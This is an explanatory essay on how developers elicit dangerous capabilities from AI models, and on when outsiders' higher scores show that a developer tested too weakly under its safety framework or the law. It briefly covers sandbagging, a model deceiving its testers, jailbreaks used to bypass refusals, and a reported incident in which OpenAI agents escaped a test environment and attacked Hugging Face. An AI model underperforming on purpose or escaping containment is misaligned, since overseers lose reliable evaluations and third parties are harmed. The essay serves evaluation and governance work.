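# When outsiders get more out of an AI model than its developer reported: judging whether the developer tested hard enough

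## Why the same model scores differently in different hands

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. These tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into well-defended computer systems or solving the laboratory problems that keep a novice from making a biological weapon. Companies and governments partly base important release decisions on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science on AI risks.

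A model's score depends partly on the people who run the test. They write the instructions, choose the software around the model, and decide how long it may work and how many times it may try. Testers use the word elicitation for getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. A team that is better at elicitation can get a much higher score from the same model, and the difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap. An outside demonstration is a case where people outside the company show higher capability than the company reported. The company may have tested carelessly or broken a public promise to test hard, or the outsiders may simply have had time, tools or methods that nobody could have expected before release.

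### From a failed test to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most of the rules in these frameworks depend on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards.

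OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI runs automated tests on a new model and fixes in advance the scores that would suggest it has reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a report for an internal group of company leaders. That group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing, and top management takes the final decision. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them even during development. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

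A developer can save money when its model scores low. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without its stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

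The statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability, inferred from its failure on tests, is a rule-out claim. Testers cannot find out whether a model helps to build a weapon by building one, so they use proxy tasks, smaller or safer tasks that the model would have to manage on the way to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it can. Written out, the inference from failure has two premises and an observation:

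1. If the model could help cause the harm, it could do the proxy tasks.
2. If it could do the proxy tasks, the testers would have seen it do them.
3. The testers did not see it do them.

A developer may argue that any model able to help cause the harm could do certain tasks, that its own model cannot do them, and that its model therefore cannot help cause the harm. This argument is valid, so the conclusion holds if both premises are true. The second premise depends on how well the developer's testers elicited the model's abilities. If outsiders get the model to do the same tasks, that premise is false, and the testers missed an ability the model had. The outsiders' result doesn't affect the first premise, which links the tasks to the harm.

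A developer can also decline to claim that its model lacks a capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, and it tightened security on that basis. By September 1, after more testing, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

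### Ways of getting more out of a model

A harmless example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. With ARC Prize's official set-up, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the poor performance to the scaffold, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated steps (also called a harness). ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model's history summarised instead of cut, the same model scored 38.3%.

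ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra and got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends both scores, because the first compares models under identical minimal conditions and the second measures how well one model does with the features its maker designed for it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a tester looking for danger needs the higher score, because an attacker has no reason to leave the memory features off.

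Prompting is the easiest way to elicit a model's abilities. A tester might tell the model to write down each rule it infers before it makes a move. Giving the model tools helps more. In a separate set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and for one maze game it built a route-finder and a program that predicted where the guards would walk.

The inference budget is the computing, tokens, time or attempts that a tester allows the model while it works. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. More reasoning does not always help, though, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. A tester can also use the budget for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a level 5% of the time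 has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty tries. Repeated attempts help most where the player can tell a success from a failure, as in a game that moves on to the next level.

Two other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which here might be records of games that people had solved. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals are a constant problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. They are rare in puzzle games, but if a level asked the player to rob a bank, an ordinary model might refuse and score zero even though it could easily solve the level.

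Each score depends on many choices. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says a claim about a model's capability that leaves out those choices is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Once a model has completed a task, we know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. The success doesn't count if the model memorised the answer, the scoring was faulty, or a person supplied the hard step. Tools also affect what a success shows about the model. ARC Prize, for example, treats Astra's results with its self-written programs as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If a success passes these checks, later failures don't disprove the capability.

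A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, partly because of chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success at each attempt. A tester who tries a hundred times has about a 37% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries five hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. After a hundred straight failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%.

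More attempts make a score more precise, but only for the configuration tested. A thousand runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that wipes its memory would measure very precisely how the model does without a memory. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. They cite a test of exploiting software flaws in which a new scaffold raised the same model's score from 5% to 71%. OpenAI accepts this limitation and describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

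A clean test report from a developer is weak reassurance. But if better elicitation can nearly always turn up something more, a gap between the developer's results and an outsider's is also weak evidence of how carefully the developer worked.

### What turns failures into an upper bound

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that developers have mainly argued that their systems lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. For this argument to hold, a developer that fails to draw out a dangerous ability must also explain why others would fail. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, sets out the standard structure for such an argument. The red team, testers who play the attacker, must be about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies. The proxy tasks used to test the model must be ones it would have to be able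 to do before it could carry out those strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to do them, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability where it exists. Finally, the model must remain incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.

How well a developer's tests bound the risk depends mostly on how its testers compare with real attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team outnumbers the people it represents and is probably more skilled, so if it cannot get dangerous help from the model, they probably cannot either. But it could not stand in for every researcher who might work on an openly released model over several years. The bound therefore holds only while conditions stay fixed, and the developer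 must repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. The developer can also leave a safety margin between the test result and the threshold to allow for error and later improvement.

Sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms during testing, could undermine the whole comparison, because an attacker might later get the full ability that the red team never saw. Redwood Research considers fine-tuning on the dangerous task a plausible remedy, provided the training penalises holding back. This is hard to ensure when people cannot recognise or demonstrate good performance themselves.

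Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, and argue that current testing methods cannot establish upper bounds at all. But they accept that for misuse by people, testers need only find what people could draw out, and that testers with helpful-only models and fine-tuning could in principle stay ahead of attackers who lack both. They doubt that testers manage this today, especially against states or anyone who has stolen the model. Their firmest objection is that models acting on their own might use abilities that no human tester had found. A useful upper bound must therefore be tied to particular people, using particular means over a particular period. Without these details, a claim that a model lacks a capability is hard to rely on or refute.

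Developers do not always explain why their tests are sufficient evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through an argument that a model is incapable of cyberattacks, requires this explanation, including evidence that the tests followed best practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point. The company listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but did not connect them to the effort a likely attacker would make.

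### Three findings that people run together

In the ARC-AGI-3 episode, the developer got a higher score than the outsider. In the reverse case, a developer would have reported 13.3% as the most its model could do, and an outsider would then have got 38.3% by switching on two settings from the developer's own products.

The developer broke its promise if it had promised to test with the best scaffolds available, but not if it had promised only to run some tests before release. The test was still weak in the second case, and a critic can fairly say so, but the complaint is then about poor work and a promise that required too little. Now suppose the outsider had instead spent four months training the model on thousands of solved games, using a method nobody had published when the model came out. That goes beyond any reasonable pre-release effort, so the result is good evidence about the model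 but almost no evidence about how diligently the developer tested it.

The size of the gap does not show whether the developer was at fault. A developer that promised to fine-tune the model and didn't has broken its promise, even if fine-tuning would not have changed the score. A huge gap can come from a method invented the following year. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it needs safeguards regardless of who was at fault. In many demonstrations, part of the gain will come from a setting that anyone could have switched on and part from months of specialist work, so whoever is judging has to separate the two before blaming anybody.

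### The questions to answer, in order

1. What did the developer promise? The answer lies in the elicitation duty, the words in a framework, code or law that say how hard the developer must try. The version in force at the time of the test is the one that counts.

2. What did the developer actually do? Its published account may name the scaffold, the number of attempts and the model version, or it may give only a score. Silence about a method does not prove that the developer left it out.

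3. Do the two results compare? They may come from different versions of the model, different tasks or different scoring. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 7.8% in one place and as 13.3% on the public games in another, and a careless reader could take the difference for better elicitation.

4. What did the outsider add? Only with like set against like can a judge assign the remaining gain to tools, computing, repeated attempts, training or skilled labour.

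5. What was known at the time? A method in common use before the release counts against a developer that ignored it. The judge should leave out methods that appeared afterwards, unless the developer had promised to keep testing or to leave a margin for them.

6. Did it matter? The higher result may cross a capability threshold, or use up the safety margin below one, and so call for safeguards that the developer did not apply. It may also leave the model so far below the threshold that the release decision would have been the same.

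## What the developer promised

An outside demonstration can expose a broken promise only if the developer made one. The promise is usually a sentence or two in a document of about twenty pages, and companies often rewrite these documents. Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. Five appeared in 2026, when the company dropped nearly everything it had promised about elicitation.

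### Finding the text in force

A model's release date determines which version of the developer's policy applied to it. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page when each version took effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was out by February 10, 2026, so version 2.2 applied to it. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, applied to anything Anthropic released from February 24.

A developer can change its policy between testing a model and releasing it. The version in force during the tests determines how hard the developer had promised to test, and the version in force at release determines what the results had to establish before the model could be released. If the two differ, anyone judging the developer fairly would need to cite both.

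A company may also have two frameworks. Shortly before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. OpenAI has made a similar split. Anyone who cites the voluntary policy to prove a breach of SB 53 is probably citing the wrong document.

Even the right version may not cover the result in dispute. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to run its full set of tests only on a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its improvement was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing), or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

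Version 2.2 also set capability thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. Hacking was on a separate list of abilities to watch, for which Anthropic promised specialised tests before or after release but did not say how hard it would push the model. So an outsider who got a mid-2025 Claude model to hack far better than Anthropic had reported did not show that the company had broken its elicitation duty.

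### Anthropic: from realistic attackers to "significant effort"

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to using 1% of compute for elicitation. An auditor could easily check that figure, but a team could comply while using the compute on poor methods. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries.

Version 2.2, of May 2025, spells out that requirement. Anthropic had to "demonstrate" that researchers, "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would test models without safety mechanisms, because an attacker might steal the model or use a prompt that gets round its refusals (a jailbreak). It would "consider" how much scaffolding,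 fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. "At minimum" it would do basic fine-tuning, so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused less.

Some of the verbs are much stronger than others. Anyone with the test records could check whether Anthropic did the basic fine-tuning. If it skipped that step and tested a model that kept refusing, it broke its promise. "Consider" commits the company to much less, because it can consider a possible gain by estimating it on paper.

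An outsider might fine-tune the model on thousands of solved virology problems and get a much higher score. This would not show that Anthropic fell below the clause's minimum, which was general fine-tuning. To show that Anthropic's demonstration failed, the outsider would have to argue that a realistic attacker could have done the same. The clause does not define that attacker. The best guide is a footnote on future improvements, which describes widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. That description covers a few graduate students with rented computers, but not a team with a private collection of unpublished laboratory data.

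By July 2026, almost all of this was gone. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating "the case for risk", for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. The rules for testing no longer mention attackers' resources, fine-tuning or models without safeguards. Anthropic's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.4 record no change to elicitation, so Anthropic almost certainly dropped the duty in the February 2026 rewrite.

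The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a dangerous ability was absent, and failing to do so counted against releasing the model without stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, the company investigates, publishes its evaluations and results in a Risk Report every three to six months, and explains its judgement. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass with weak tests if it ran them on time.

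Weaker wording in a promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. A company can test harder than it promised, but if it stopped, it would be accountable only for what it had promised.

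### OpenAI: two documents, two levels of detail

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is more specific than anything in Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations are "intended to approximate the full capability" that the adversary in its threat model could extract. To do this, it would use the highest-capability system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds".

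The promise opens weakly with "intended to approximate", since a company can intend something and fail. But the list of means that follows describes what OpenAI does, so test records could contradict it. Suppose OpenAI had tested a model for hacking with its memory features switched off, as in ARC Prize's standard set-up for the puzzle games. Because those features came from OpenAI's own products, it would be very hard to argue that the test used the best scaffold available.

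The word "presently" means the company can't be faulted for missing scaffolds that appear after the test. "Best" is less clear. It could mean the best published scaffold for the task, the best one OpenAI had in house, or the best one anyone had. The last standard would be impossible to meet, so a fair judge would settle on the best scaffold OpenAI had or could have found with a reasonable search.

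OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of matching the test to the access people will have. It would fine-tune a model for testing if it planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone run and modify it. An outsider who fine-tunes a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers has gone beyond the promised testing, unless OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Introducing such a service is one of the changes that can lead OpenAI to retest an existing model. OpenAI also didn't specify a number of attempts. If an outsider succeeds once in a thousand tries, the text gives grounds to ask only whether the imagined adversary would have had the resources for a thousand tries.

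OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is much less detailed on all of this. OpenAI says the document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice. It describes a risk assessment that includes "state-of-the-art evaluations", treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, and applies safety margins. It doesn't require tests to include scaffolds, and it doesn't cover refusals.

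OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. That seems a weak basis for a lawyer for California to argue that the legal document includes the promises in the older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI also says that the *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where it goes beyond the law. OpenAI's specific promises are in the voluntary document, and its general ones are in the document that California can enforce directly. Since OpenAI was rewriting the voluntary document in August 2026, a judge has to check for any later release whether a new version had replaced it.

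### The other large developers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and finds elicitation clauses in seven, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI's policy had no such clause, so no outside result could show that xAI had broken a promise about elicitation.

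In the versions METR compared, Microsoft came closest to Anthropic's old standard. It named fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds and tools, and called for extrapolating the effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. Meta aimed to account for the tools and scaffolds a particular attacker might use. Amazon set the ambitious aim of finding the outer bounds of a model's critical capabilities but said little about method.

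Google DeepMind instead aimed to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with it. By that standard, a higher score from an ordinary commercial coding agent counts more against the developer than one from an exotic attack tool, because the coding agent is the kind of system Google DeepMind said it would try to anticipate.

These clauses date from 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so the 2025 wording doesn't establish what a developer promised for a model released in late 2026.

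### The European Code and the state of the art

The most demanding text is the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

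Appendix 3.2 of that chapter commits signatories to test with at least a state-of-the-art level of elicitation, using methods that minimise the risk of missing an ability and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Its examples are changing how much computing power a model may use during the test, adapting scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering. At a minimum, the test must match both what realistic misusers could get out of the model and the way people will use it, including the scaffolds and tools in products the company is planning or that already exist for similar models.

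The requirement about ordinary use matters because a developer can't dispute how its own product works the way it might dispute what a terrorist group could build. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for dangerous capabilities without the memory settings used in its own products, the test would have failed this requirement regardless of what attackers could do.

The Code also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers accept as the best at the time, so a company can't answer a critic by pointing out that no rival used the method either. The definition's weakness is that it doesn't say when a new method joins the forefront, which moves every week. A scaffold that has led public rankings for six months plainly counts, but one that a university group posted three days before the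 test probably doesn't, because no team could have found, checked and adapted it in time.

A company can put the same duty into its own framework in a few words. An example framework from METR (2025) requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques "to avoid underestimating model capabilities". OpenAI applies "state-of-the-art" to its evaluations in general, so the term could equally refer to the choice of tasks or the effort behind them.

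The texts with the most bearing on OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows.

| Text | Whose effort the test must match | Methods named | Safeguards off? | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 (May 2025) | Realistic attackers, by extrapolation | Basic fine-tuning required; scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting considered | Yes | Strong: "demonstrate", and "will" for the minimum |
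| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | No comparison given | None | Not mentioned | Firm verb, vague object: "will put significant effort" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | Highest settings, best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Yes, with negligible refusals | Medium: "intended to approximate" |
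| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | No comparison given | None | Not mentioned | Weak: a description of current practice |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 (July 2025) | Realistic misusers, and the expected users | Computing, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompting | Not named, but a refusing model would hide abilities | Strong: signatories "will" do it |

For a Claude model released in Europe in the autumn of 2026, the Code requires far more than Anthropic's own voluntary policy does, so a critic who reads only the policy will miss the stricter duty.

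### When a shortfall breaks the law

Until 2026 a company that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly its reputation. Williams and Freund describe these policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. In the United States the more ambitious bills failed, and the ones that passed mirror what the industry already did, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. As a result, American law mostly holds a developer to the policy it chose to write.

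SB 53 applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Efficient training can keep a very capable model below that line, so anyone judging the developer should check that the law covers the model. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but the statute doesn't require any particular level of elicitation.

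The company breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it listed this accountability among the law's merits, along with a duty to report on the steps taken under the framework before releasing a powerful new model.

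SB 53 has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It covers only statements, so it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test a version of its model that does not refuse requests. Its staff test the ordinary model by mistake, and the developer reports that the model lacks a dangerous ability. An outsider then shows that the model has that ability. The developer has failed to follow its framework, and an honest mistake does not excuse that failure, though it may reduce the penalty. The false report may be excusable if the people who wrote it had good reason to think the tests had gone as planned.

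If the company had tested as promised, and the outsider had succeeded with a method nobody knew at the time, there would probably be no violation, because the rule-out claim would have been honest and reasonable, though wrong. If the framework had promised only "state-of-the-art evaluations", the Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the phrase covers refusals.

SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, a gap that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects the state to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions to find violations. An outside demonstration would be another such lead. It can give the Attorney General a reason to ask for the test records, which the outsiders themselves will rarely have.

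Older laws may also apply to the voluntary policies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to its chief scientist's account in Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. California sued OpenAI in November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

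The complaint's opening allegations concern containment and monitoring, and no court has ruled on them. But the same reasoning could apply to a company that told customers it tested with the best available scaffolds and then didn't. If courts accept it, moving the specific promises into a voluntary document will protect a company less than it might hope. Negligence and product liability law may also require a level of effort that no company promised.

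Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not govern a release in 2026. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The AI Act is different because it sets its own standard. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has this duty, and it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

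The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so a regulator may one day produce the outside demonstration. A fine requires intent or negligence, so a company that missed an ability despite using the best known methods has a good defence. A company will struggle to defend leaving its own product's tools out of the test.

### Vague duties and flexible ones

The Future of Life Institute says AI companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated twelve companies' frameworks, found the commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the companies had kept them. Much of that vagueness is a choice, since the median framework scores about 18% and a company that copied every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%.

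The Midas Project, a watchdog group, makes a harsher charge in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It argues that companies write the standards they are graded by, and that they seem to set aside their commitments when keeping them would delay a release. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity.

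At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before large-scale internal use. But the same entry says part of the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long plans without direction. OpenAI took those words to mean that the safeguards were required only for models with that autonomy. The stricter reading, that they are required regardless, seems more natural because the line requiring them contains no such condition. Still, OpenAI's own wording leaves room for the company's reading.

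Developers have a serious case for flexibility. Anthropic found that fixed test methods went out of date as research moved on, and that a three-month timetable pushed its teams to test often rather than well. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and it had to record the delay as a failure to follow the policy. Rules should not penalize developers for improving their tests. Anthropic makes the same point about federal law, warning against locking in technical approaches that may stop making sense.

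This argument justifies the October 2024 change, because a fixed share of computing can become the wrong amount within a year. A standard based on "realistic attackers" still applies as attackers get better tools, and one based on the "best presently-available scaffolds" still applies as scaffolds improve. An outsider can check a test against either of these flexible standards but not against "significant effort", so the need for flexibility doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the attacker standard in 2026.

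A better explanation is that Anthropic relies less than it used to on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It now plans to keep its stronger protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons whatever the next test shows, so it matters less whether the testers found everything. The company had also said in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model could automate junior research work, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. But the policy still has higher thresholds, for novel weapons and for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and weak elicitation could lead the company to conclude that a model is below one of them when it isn't.

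When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, when the older wording applied, it found that some evaluations had left out basic methods: taking the best of several answers, and having the model reason in writing before it answered. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had missed much, but it publicly listed the omission as a failure to meet the letter of its policy. The same omission would probably not breach a promise of "significant effort", because a team can work hard and still leave out a basic method. Only something close to neglect would, such as running no capability tests at all on a much stronger model.

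Anthropic can write a flexible promise that is also easy to check. In version 3.4, it plans for when its models can automate research. One goal is an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for flaws. Comparing the two sets of findings would show whether it had succeeded. The company could similarly promise that its testers will get at least as much capability out of a model as outsiders with the same access.

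## What the developer did, and how far outsiders can tell

To compare a developer's promise with its test, a reader has to find out how the developer ran the test. Most of the public evidence is in the system card (also called a model card or model report), which a developer publishes with a new model to report its test results. Some companies also publish risk reports, which use those results to argue that their models are acceptably safe. Outside testers such as METR sometimes publish their own findings. These documents usually name some of the methods but leave out details needed to repeat the tests.

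### The items to look for

| Item | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Model variant | Which snapshot the developer tested, and whether it had refusal training, safety filters or both |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, search the web or use specialist software |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, how it handled memory, and whether anyone adapted it to the task |
| Token and time limits | The limits, and how many runs hit them |
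| Attempts | How many tries the model had, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Refusals | How many tasks the model declined, and how the scoring treated them |
| Prompt iterations | How many versions of the instructions the testers tried |
| Staff time | How many people worked on elicitation, for how long, and with what expertise |
| Failed runs | Whether anyone read them, and what the testers changed as a result |

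Staff time and failed runs probably reveal the most about how careful the developer was. A team can choose a good scaffold and a generous budget but never notice that a broken tool ruined half the runs, a problem that someone reading twenty failures would find in an afternoon.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM's 28 criteria include whether the developer names the exact model version, lists the safety measures active during the test, and describes its elicitation in enough detail. For most tests, two of the three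 researchers independently marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their verdicts to the companies for comment.

Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. None of the three companies gave full details of its elicitation for any test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols. Anthropic did so for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind for at most 5 of 19.

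These scores measure what the companies wrote, so a company could test badly and still score well. Because STREAM came out after the three reports, a low score doesn't show that a company broke a reporting rule. None of the standard's headline questions covers staff hours or whether anyone read the failed runs.

Reports by outside testers have similar gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record of who ran a test, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each point, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The sample included reports by METR and the British government's AI institute as well as by developers. The average was 1.15 for methods but 0.35 for access and resources, which cover computing, time and funding. Thirteen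 of the 20 reports had nothing on that point, and none had a full account.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' disclosures with the elicitation clause in the European Code of Practice. Its findings for particular models are below.

| Company and model | Attempts and computing | Scaffolds and tools | Prompting | Helpful-only versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts on long virology tasks | Both, in hacking and weapons tests | Revised after study of failures, in weapons tests | In weapons tests |
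| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in hacking tests; several runs in AI research tests | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | "Where relevant" | Yes, tests not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; run and time budgets in AI research tests | Scaffolds in hacking, AI research and deception tests; tools in hacking tests | In weapons and hacking tests | None listed |
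| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Some of these entries are precise enough for outsiders to compare their own effort with the developer's. Google DeepMind gave its model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on AI research tasks, about 32 hours in total either way. An outsider who let the model work for 300 hours could show that they had clearly made more effort. Anthropic's entry on prompting is the only one that shows staff studying failures.

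Google DeepMind looks much better here than in the STREAM comparison, probably because Reed and colleagues covered only chemistry and biology. The company disclosed more about its tests of hacking and AI research. Checking what a company disclosed about the field in dispute is therefore more reliable than going by its general reputation for openness.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, clearly states which of the two models Anthropic used in each test. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also made a helpful-only version.

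Mythos is different from that helpful-only version, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos has no safeguards, but reports elsewhere that it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. So a low Mythos score on a hacking test could be partly due to refusals.

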